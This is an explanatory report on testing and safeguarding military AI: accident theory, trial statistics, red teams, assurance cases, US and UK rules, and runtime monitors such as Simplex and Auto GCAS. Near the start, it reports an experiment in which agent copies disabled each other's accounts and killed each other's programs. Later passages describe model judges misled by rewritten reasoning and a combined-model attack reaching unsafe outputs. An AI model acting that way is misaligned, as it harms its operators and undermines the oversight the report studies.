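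The exchange could pause trading for everyone, but no one has that power over two opposing armies. Each side may also refuse to stop first, because it can't tell whether the other side's attacks were a mistake. Neither side can safely test beforehand how its systems will interact with the enemy's, because it has no copy of the enemy's current software.

The comparison with financial trading is open to doubt. Trading programs can buy and sell thousands of times a second, whereas drones have to fly to their targets and can run out of ammunition. Governments can let machines shoot down incoming missiles and still leave the decision to retaliate to people. There is no publicly known case of a flash war. A short, limited exchange of fire between border drones seems much more likely than a large war that begins and ends before anyone notices, but that exchange might still lead leaders into a longer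 conflict.

Anthropic tested how software agents behave when their goals conflict by ordering three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable one another's accounts and shut down one another's programs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The improvement is encouraging, but these agents could leave each other messages and had no reason to distrust them once the misunderstanding was clear, whereas opposing armies would have reason to distrust each other's messages.

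### Are such accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely causes a disaster in another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected small faults there to combine into large accidents. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often.

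Perrow's theory also explains why better management may not be enough. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because operators have to react quickly and together. If the system is also complex, it needs local control too, because only the people close to a problem may understand it. An organisation can't fully provide both. Adding alarms and backups may not help either, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

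Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a false nuclear alert in 1979 that fits the theory well. Data from a training tape entered the American missile warning computers while a circuit at a ground station briefly failed. The computers reported a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Neither fault alone would have been very alarming, and few people would have thought to test the combination.

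Networks of military AI agents seem complex and tightly coupled. Their designers can't list every way the agents might interact, and an error can reach a commander's screen within seconds. But Perrow's theory doesn't give the probability of an accident. It is also hard to disprove, because after any accident an investigator can usually find some complexity and tight coupling to blame.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some groups, including those running the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, operate dangerous technology with very few accidents. These organisations defer to experts, work hard to learn from failures, and let experienced operators bypass some procedures when safety requires it. They also move authority up or down depending on the situation, which eases the conflict that Perrow thought unavoidable. Some scholars have proposed these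 organisations as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

High-reliability organisations would be difficult to copy. They depend on experienced operators, but the Patriot crews that Hawley described changed jobs before they became proficient. Even experienced operators need time to catch an error, and agents that pass it along in seconds may leave them none. The strong safety record of nuclear ships also comes largely from operating reactors and aircraft, rather than from fighting an enemy who tries to cause accidents. Still, the ship incident shows that a careful reader can stop an error even at a late stage.

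Ding argues that both theories start too late, because they concentrate on what happens after a military has fielded its software. One study of military aviation accidents attributed 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the stage when developers work out the basic concept. US defence software has often followed a "waterfall" process, in which contractors complete the requirements, design, development and testing in sequence, so soldiers often don't get to try a product until late in the process. According to Ding, this leads to confusing displays, undiscovered weaknesses and known problems that are hard to fix. Hawley told him that an insect landing on an early Patriot interface could change its settings, but the Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent so much on it.

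Ding cites the Patriot failure at Dhahran as evidence against both older theories. Engineers understood the clock error and had written a correction, so the failure wasn't the kind of unforeseeable interaction Perrow described. Ding also argues that better crew discipline wouldn't have prevented it, because the developers hadn't understood how long soldiers would leave the system running. This second argument is less convincing. The Army had received the Israeli data two weeks before the failure, and an organisation that learned quickly from failures might have told every crew to restart the computer each day.

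Ding's account is most useful where one contractor builds a product for one group of users. It supports involving soldiers earlier and releasing software in small steps, an approach that Ding finds reduced risks in software used during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. But a cascade often spreads from one product to another. In the CNAS scenario, each company could have consulted its users throughout development and still produced a munition whose behaviour conflicted with that of the other company's. CNAS therefore also recommends that the Pentagon develop standards for how such systems should behave together, much as human operators learn common procedures.

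## How much can testing establish before a system is fielded?

Testing is good at finding common faults, but it becomes very expensive when the failures that matter are rare. Even thousands of trials without a failure are weak evidence about conditions that the trials left out.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a drone completes *n* independent test flights without a failure. If its true failure rate per flight is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The value of *p* that makes this chance 5% is an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. When *n* is large, the limit is very close to 3/*n*, so statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

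| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Errors in a million decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 |

On the assumptions given earlier, the Patriot batteries of 2003 needed an error rate of about 1 in 50 million to have a good chance of shooting down no friendly aircraft. Demonstrating that rate would take 150 million error-free trials. Very small trials establish almost nothing. Two hits in two attempts, enough to pass the Ukrainian ministry's trial of guidance modules, rule out only miss rates above 78%.

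A test this strict also rejects good systems. A drone that fails once in 20,000 flights fails half as often as a 1 in 10,000 standard allows, yet it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 flights without a failure. Allowing one failure raises its chance of passing to 32%, but the test then needs about 47,000 flights.

At 50 flights a day, 30,000 flights take 600 days. If every flight destroys a $500 drone, the drones cost $15 million in total, which a large military could pay. The same number of $1 million missiles would cost $30 billion.

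Software engineers faced this problem long before machine learning became common. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered the failure rate that airliner controls need, around one per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would require a single copy to run for about 340,000 years without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that after 1,000 hours without a failure, someone with no other information should expect only about an even chance of another 1,000 without one.

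Few weapons need to be that reliable in every respect. A drone that misses one target in ten may still be worth buying, and a few hundred test flights can show whether it meets that standard, but not whether it attacks friendly troops once in 100,000 flights. A sensible test plan therefore sets a separate standard for each kind of failure.

### When the trials don't resemble the war

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they cover the same mix of conditions as actual use, and that the system stays the same. The first assumption fails when drones fly together and share a flaw, as in the example of 30,000 misleading successes, and the second can fail even more badly.

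Suppose all 30,000 trial flights take place in clear air, but a tenth of combat flights will be in smoke. The trials put an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate in clear air but no limit on the rate in smoke. The overall rate could therefore be as high as 10%, however many more flights the testers make in clear air. If they add 300 flights in smoke and none fails, the limit in smoke becomes 1 in 100 and the overall limit roughly 1 in 900.

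The conditions in which testers fly matter more than the number of flights, but testers have to anticipate smoke before they can test in it. They also have to guess how common it will be. An enemy who sees drones struggling in smoke may use it everywhere, and the upper limit on the failure rate then rises to the 1 in 100 that the smoke flights support.

Updates undermine the third assumption. Strictly, a retrained model is a new system, so its count of clean trials restarts at zero. With weekly updates and 50 flights a day, testers get 350 flights on each version, which can only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 117. They could count earlier flights too, but only by assuming that the update made nothing worse. Delaying updates would allow more flights on each version, but if an enemy introduces a new trick every 60 days, as in the earlier example, testers have time for only 3,000 flights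 before conditions change again.

The Pentagon usually measures a system's maturity by technology readiness levels, which run from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operations. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI system could reach level 7, a prototype that works in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose separate checks on matters the scale leaves out, such as whether the training data suit the mission and whether operators know the system's limits.

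### Simulation, red teams and reliability growth

Browne and Bailey estimate that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, which a computer can run without destroying any drones. But a simulator contains only the causes of failure that its builders included. Suppose a drone fails on 1 flight in 1,000, and 40% of those failures have causes missing from the simulator, such as an overheated processor. Even if engineers fixed every failure they saw in simulation, the drone would still fail on 1 flight in 2,500, no matter how many more simulated flights they ran.

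Simulators may leave out a large share of the causes of failure. Self-driving car companies hadn't foreseen the types of crash that made up 83% of the total in California, so a simulator based on their expectations would probably have omitted many of them. Simulators can also exaggerate a danger. The decals that often fooled a classifier in computer simulation failed all 21 times on model vehicles.

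Testers can check a simulator by flying some of the same scenarios for real and comparing the results. This works best when testing starts early and is repeated. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies were not fully consistent with early, repeated testing or with the use of digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a system.

A red team is a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail. In a week, it might find a failure that would occur once in 100,000 ordinary flights. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, recommends using red teams to test military AI in battlefield conditions that never appeared in its training. But the results don't give a failure rate, because the team picks the hardest cases it can think of. If 10 of 50 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean the system will fail 20% of the time in a war.

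Two red teams working separately can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are 30 in total, including 5 that neither team found. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the same easy flaws.

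The red team also has to attack the system in the form soldiers will use. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two language models each complied with fewer than 3% of an attacker's requests when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43% of the time.

Reliability growth models describe systems that engineers repair as they test. In one common model, the total number of failures after *t* flights is *atᵇ*, where *b* is below 1 if the repairs are working. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, a drone has 20 failures in its first 400 flights and 100 in its first 10,000. Its failure rate is 1 in 40 flights at the 400-flight mark and 1 in 200 at the 10,000-flight mark, but it reaches 1 in 10,000 only after 25 million flights.

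The model is useful for judging whether a programme is on course, but it assumes that conditions stay the same and that repairs keep working as well as before. That is reasonable when the repair is fixing a loose cable, but much less so when it is retraining a classifier, which can add new errors.

### Why agents weaken test evidence

AI agents make it harder to argue from tests to use. In August 2026, Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents on military testing, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, and concluded that agents weaken all of them:

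| What ordinary testing assumes | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort its behaviour into types and sample each type | It makes its own plans, and similar-looking plans can have very different effects |
| Testers know what inputs it will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | It may gain tools or sub-agents after approval |
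| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Early differences affect later steps, and memory can link one run to the next |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory can change its behaviour without any new version |
| Its goal stays the same | It may reorder its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | One agent's input is text that another agent has just written |
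| A person can understand it and step in | It may act too fast, or give one person too much to watch |

Their example for the first assumption is an agent that proposes two troop movements. One sends a maintenance unit to another support area. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might check only the first.

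Richard and colleagues think that testing can still support narrower claims, if the methods mature. A military probably can't show that an agent is "reliable in command and control", but it might be able to show that the agent suits one defined role, that a checker blocks certain actions unless someone has authorised them, or that results vary between runs only within a measured range. Testers would also have to grade the steps an agent took, since it can reach an acceptable plan by using a tool it had no permission to use.

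Grading an agent's steps by hand is slow, so developers often use another language model as the judge. The review cites evidence that these judges may change their verdicts when the grading instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. In one study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Model judges are therefore better suited to selecting runs for a person to examine than to certifying a system.

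Small improvements are also hard to detect. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs. A tester who compared two designs by running each once could easily have preferred the worse one.

The study analyses methods and does not report an experiment. Richard and colleagues inferred most of the weaknesses from how agents work, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Rabanser and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, support the concern about repeated runs, but no comparable public data exist for military agents.

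### An assurance case for one drone

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it and the argument that links the two. Richard and colleagues believe that agents undermine the argument more than the claim or the evidence. The test results may be accurate and the claim clear, but the results no longer support the claim.

The same thing can happen with a simple drone. Suppose its makers claim that if a pilot locks it on to an armoured vehicle in daylight and jamming then cuts the link, it attacks something else on fewer than 1 flight in 100. Their case might look like this:

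| What has to be true | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The software stays locked on the chosen vehicle | 300 flights on a range with no wrong attack | The target vehicle was always alone |
| The enemy has no trick that shifts the lock | A red team tried for two weeks and failed | The enemy has longer, and may have a captured drone |
| Drones at the front run the tested software | Each drone reports its version before take-off | The next update makes the flights out of date |
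| Crews use it only in daylight | Crews kept to the rule in an exercise | Nobody was shooting at them |

The first row may contain the weakest link, although its 300 clean flights are exactly what the rule of three requires. Suppose that another vehicle passes close to the target on a tenth of combat flights, and the software switches to it one time in five. The drone then attacks the wrong vehicle on 2% of flights, twice the claimed limit, even though the makers reported every test honestly.

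The testers could fly another 300 times with a second vehicle passing close by. They could also narrow the claim to targets that are alone, which would require no more tests. But a pilot who locks on from 500 metres can't know whether a lorry will drive past in the next 18 seconds, so the narrower claim would be hard to use.

Setting the case out like this lets a critic notice that the vehicles were always alone and object to it. It doesn't help with a weakness nobody has thought of. The people who write the case usually want the drone approved, so someone independent needs to read it.

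### What the rules require

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 2023 text, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires realistic tests to show that a weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. After a software change, developers have to test again to make sure the weapon's safety features still work.

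Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon also needs a review by senior officials before development and again before deployment, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by a person are generally exempt, and that exemption probably covers most drones with terminal guidance. Decision-support software like Maven mostly falls outside the Pentagon's directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system.

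The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. Programme offices therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough.

A new version of the directive may be coming. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text seems to be public.

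Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Unlike the American directive, it covers military AI in general and not only weapons, so it would apply to a system like Maven. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires teams to assess risks throughout a system's life. Like the directive, it lets the people responsible for each system decide how much testing it needs.

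### Who checks

In the United States, each military service tests its own weapons. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads a separate Pentagon office that oversees those tests and evaluates major programmes independently. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). It previously had 94 staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so the order cut it by about half. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts. That is more civilians than Military Times counted, so the two may be counting different groups.

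Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. A year later, GAO (2026) found that the cuts limited how widely and thoroughly the office could oversee weapons. Some remaining staff had taken on more programmes, or programmes in areas they didn't know well. Breaking Defense adds that troops could therefore receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

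Much new technology now goes through a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026, the Pentagon's test office was overseeing 15 of about 110 active fast-track programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The others may still have gone through their own service's tests, but the office's staff told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

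GAO has also looked at individual AI projects, questioning officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their system's requirements didn't follow the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which call for verification and real-time monitoring. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to establish a rate for all 300. The office that teaches these principles was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

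Testing may also move closer to the units that use the weapons. A Senate proposal would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its testers would understand what soldiers need and could work quickly, but they would answer to a commander whose job was to field more autonomous systems.

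### Test first or field early?

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy calls for aggressive timelines, more experimentation and fewer bureaucratic barriers, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs 'AI-First' Military Strategy*. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth began in September, applies a similar approach to drones and other autonomous systems. Its leaders want the military to choose which systems to buy in quantity based on exercises, competitions and combat performance, and they promise that nothing will be "declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

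One reason to field a system early is that use reveals faults testers don't think of, as happened with self-driving cars. Another is that people die while they wait for it. In a September memo on defences against drones, Hegseth told commanders to weigh both the risk of waiting and the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also allows temporary approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk, and requires officials to reuse another service's test results for the same threat.

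The argument about delay is sound where the need is urgent. Suppose a new defence would save five soldiers a month. During six more months of testing, 30 more soldiers would die, so the testing would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 30 deaths. Reusing test results also makes sense if the conditions match. A jammer that is safe at a desert base may interfere with ambulance radios in a city.

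Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that before states deploy targeting software, they should prove that people using it can still verify targets and take the precautions the law requires. In their view, the test should cover the software, data, operators and commanders working together at the speed of a real campaign, so a model's score on a fixed set of questions isn't enough.

They also question what the Pentagon measures. The Pentagon reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. That would reduce an hour's work to about two minutes, but the figure doesn't measure whether the answers were right.

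Learning from use can also do harm. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong vehicle on 1% of flights. An army that discovers this over 3,000 test flights wrecks about 30 dummies, but discovering it over the same number of combat flights means about 30 wrong attacks. Some of the victims may be civilians, who had no say in the decision to use the drone and gain nothing from its improvement.

Even after fielding a system, an army may not learn how often it attacks the wrong targets. A commander who picks systems by combat performance will usually look first at hit rates, which don't count wrong attacks. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

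In practice, the two sides disagree more about how much evidence should come before fielding than about whether to test. No military can find every fault before it fields a system, but even one in a hurry benefits from a few hundred test flights in smoke. The right amount of testing depends on how visible the errors are and whom they harm. A gun that shoots down drones over an empty stretch of front is a good candidate for early use, since its crew can see it miss and few bystanders are at risk. Targeting software is less suitable because a wrong entry on a target list can't be told apart from the others until after the strike, and sometimes not for years.

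## How can one system be kept within safe limits in use?

Testing can't find every fault in a learned system, so engineers also add safeguards that limit what the system can do while running. These safeguards work very well against some dangers, such as flying into the ground, and much less well against others, such as attacking the wrong vehicle.

### The Simplex design

Runtime assurance means adding a simple, verified monitor that takes control when a complex system is about to leave safe limits. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. It has four parts:

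- The complex controller does the job well, but nobody can verify everything it might do. It can be a neural network or a human pilot.
- The backup controller does something simple, such as braking, that engineers can verify.
- The monitor tracks measurements such as position and speed.
- The switching rule decides which controller's commands reach the motors.

The switching rule has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose a drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour towards the edge of its permitted area and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs about 77 metres to stop (*v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* is its braking rate). If it is 50 metres from the edge, still at full speed, it hasn't broken any rule yet but can't avoid crossing the edge. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states,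 which break no rule now, from recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe.

At each check, the monitor takes the complex controller's next command and predicts where it would put the drone by the following check. If the backup could still stop the drone from there, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over. With ten checks a second, the drone moves about 3 metres between checks, so the backup takes over about 80 metres from the edge. With one check a second, the backup would have to take over at about 105 metres.

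A drone that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, however badly the complex controller behaves, because the monitor only allows commands that lead to another recoverable state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers can therefore retrain the controller without repeating the safety proof. This is a big advantage over testing, where engineers have to restart the count of clean trials with each new version.

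The proof holds only if the model of the drone is right. If a tailwind reduces the braking rate to 4 metres per second every second, the drone needs about 96 metres to stop and ends up 16 metres outside its area. Engineers can assume weaker brakes, but then the backup interrupts more safe flights. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats finding a rule that is safe without being too cautious as the key to making the design work.

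The monitor could also be faulty, so engineers usually keep it and the backup simple enough to prove that they work. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. The backup proposes a recovery plan, and the monitor checks it before the system relies on it. If the next plan fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed.

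### Ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student over the radio to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

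Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS as their main example of Simplex, with a human pilot as the complex controller. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path would touch the buffer, the system starts the recovery. On the F-16, the recovery is always the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull, which pilots know from their training.

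Auto GCAS's developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot had warned that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. It therefore doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a part it depends on has failed, and pilots can override it.

A 1995 study tested when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots by having them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 310 metres in that time.

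In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If the recoveries were independent, the rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than about 1 in 560. By August 2020 the system had saved ten pilots in nine F-16s, according to a sponsored article in Defense One, *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020). *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, so the system's potential is large.

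A count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. Still, an unconscious pilot could hardly have recovered the aircraft in 2016, so that case is strong evidence that the system works. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The F-35's version relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, so a false satellite signal or a map error might undermine it even if its software is correct.

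### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. When learned controllers began flying it in late 2022, the school kept a safety system from the 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. If the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said every test flight had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

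Early flights differed in some ways from the simulations, according to DARPA (2023). Such differences are less dangerous when a separate monitor checks the real aircraft.

In 2023 the learned controllers fought mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. The controllers may still have reached a limit, because the automatic trips are separate from that switch.

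The monitor was only one of the precautions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a safety analysis for a flight test of this kind, calls for clear weather, a fixed altitude band and scenarios that the team has already tried in simulation, none of which a combat unit can count on.

A safety trip ends the experiment abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A that mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

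command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here *h* is the safety margin that would remain if the backup took over now, and β sets how early the backup begins to intervene. If *h* is in metres and β is 0.01, the backup has less than 1% of the control when the margin is 500 metres, 37% at 100 metres and all of it at zero.

In September 2024 a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. All 14 tests succeeded, although the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. This happened because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than in the model, which also represented the aircraft as a single point and left out wind. These flights didn't use a learned controller, but the method doesn't depend on who or what gives the commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*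 (2024) describes a related filter that kept a neural network within limits in a simulated X-62A.

ExecutiveGov reports that the X-62A test aircraft flew two campaigns in April 2026 to show that it could follow an AI's commands without exceeding limits set by its users. In one, an AI agent used live infrared data to make 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. Flight limits constrain how an aircraft approaches its target, but they can't establish whether it has identified the correct target.

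### Why target identity is harder

The rule "stay above 1,000 metres" is easy to write as an inequality: altitude − 1,000 ≥ 0. An instrument measures the altitude, and engineers can prove how the aircraft will respond when it pulls up. Nobody can write a similar inequality for "this vehicle is a tank". A monitor that checked this would have to recognise tanks itself, which is the problem the classifier is meant to solve. A second classifier can help, but it is no easier to verify than the first and may make the same mistakes.

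Holding fire is a simple backup that is available until the weapon attacks, but there is no reliable way to know when to switch to it.

Simple checks can cover some facts about identity, such as a vehicle's location or whether an aircraft answers a friendly identification signal. But a rule can be wrong even when it is programmed correctly, like the overly broad missile criteria that Patriot applied to the British Tornado. And a list of protected buildings wouldn't have saved the school in Minab if the list had come from the same outdated database.

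A collision monitor might have kept the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia clear of the building. But if the Ukrainian account is right, the drone would then have flown on to the propane tanks.

Software agents have the same problem. A simple rule can block a strike order that lacks a commander's approval, but it can't establish whether the proposed target is a barracks or a school.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

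Since no simple check of identity exists, engineers try to detect when a classifier's label is unreliable. One type of detector uses the list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture before choosing a label. Similar pictures usually produce similar lists, so the detector measures how far a new picture's list is from those of the training pictures. If the distance is above a threshold, the system abstains by holding fire or asking a person. The detector might flag the combine harvester that a classifier labelled a tank with 98% confidence.

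Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar pictures they choose. If a detector was trained on tanks and trucks, a cow should be easy to reject, but a new model of truck is much harder. A miss rate measured on cows is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate on new trucks. No military seems to have published false-alarm and miss rates for a detector in a fielded weapon.

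Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 5% of familiar pictures and misses 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 50 of 1,000 pictures are unfamiliar, the system abstains on about 88, more than half of them familiar, and the detector misses ten unfamiliar ones. If the enemy uses smoke and odd-looking covers to make half of the pictures unfamiliar, the system abstains on 425 and the detector misses 100 unfamiliar ones. Both the abstentions and the errors can help the enemy, since a drone does it no harm if it holds fire or misses.

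An enemy with a copy of the software can also design a pattern that fools both the classifier and the detector. And the detector can't catch changes that look familiar, such as an ammunition van that looks like a bread van.

A system can also abstain when its confidence is too low. Suppose commanders consider a wrong attack 19 times as bad as failing to attack a real target. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 19/20, or 95%. This rule works only if the system is calibrated, which the Air Force's experimental recogniser was not.

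A method called conformal prediction lists possible labels for each new picture instead of relying directly on the system's stated confidence. It uses a separate set of labelled pictures to work out how many labels to list, so that the list includes the correct one at least 95% of the time on average. A weapon could then be set to attack only when "tank" is the sole label on the list. But the guarantee can fail if the new pictures come from a different distribution than the labelled ones. Even when it holds, it is an average over all pictures, so more than 5% of the attacks could still be wrong.

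### Limits on area, time, targets and attacks

A military can also reduce a weapon's damage potential without making its classifier any more accurate. Suppose a drone with six missiles searches an area for four hours after the enemy has left. A hundred civilian vehicles an hour pass through, and the drone mistakes 1% of those it examines for targets:

| Limit | Civilian vehicles examined | Average wrong attacks |
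|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 3.8 |
| A quarter of the area | 100 | 1.0 |
| One hour instead of four | 100 | 1.0 |
| Only vehicles over 8 metres long (one civilian vehicle in five) | 80 | 0.8 |
| No more than two attacks | 400 | 1.9 |
| All four limits | 5 | 0.05 |

Together, the four limits reduce the drone's wrong attacks from nearly four per mission to about one every 20 missions, although it still misclassifies 1% of the civilian vehicles it examines.

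When the enemy is present, these limits also make a drone miss real targets. A drone that searches a quarter of the area for a quarter of the time will find about a sixteenth of them, if they are spread evenly. A shorter search leaves the proportion of wrong attacks roughly the same, because it prevents correct and wrong attacks alike. Choosing an area with many enemy vehicles and few civilians is better, because it raises the base rate of real targets.

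Some limits are easier to enforce than others. A weapon needs only a counter to enforce a cap on attacks and a clock to enforce a time limit. An area limit requires an accurate position, which an enemy may be able to falsify. A limit on target type such as "only tanks" is the hardest to enforce. A weapon limited to active radars can at least check for a radar signal, though that wouldn't protect a friendly radar.

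Approval to use a system can also have a time limit. For AI agents, whose behaviour may change in use, Richard and colleagues recommend defining when test evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

### Stopping or carrying on

When a safeguard detects a problem, a factory robot can usually just stop, but a weapon that stops may leave troops undefended, and a drone that lands behind enemy lines gives the enemy a copy of its software. Sofia and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper on defence software that continuing in a degraded state is often better than halting, because doing nothing can make the mission fail.

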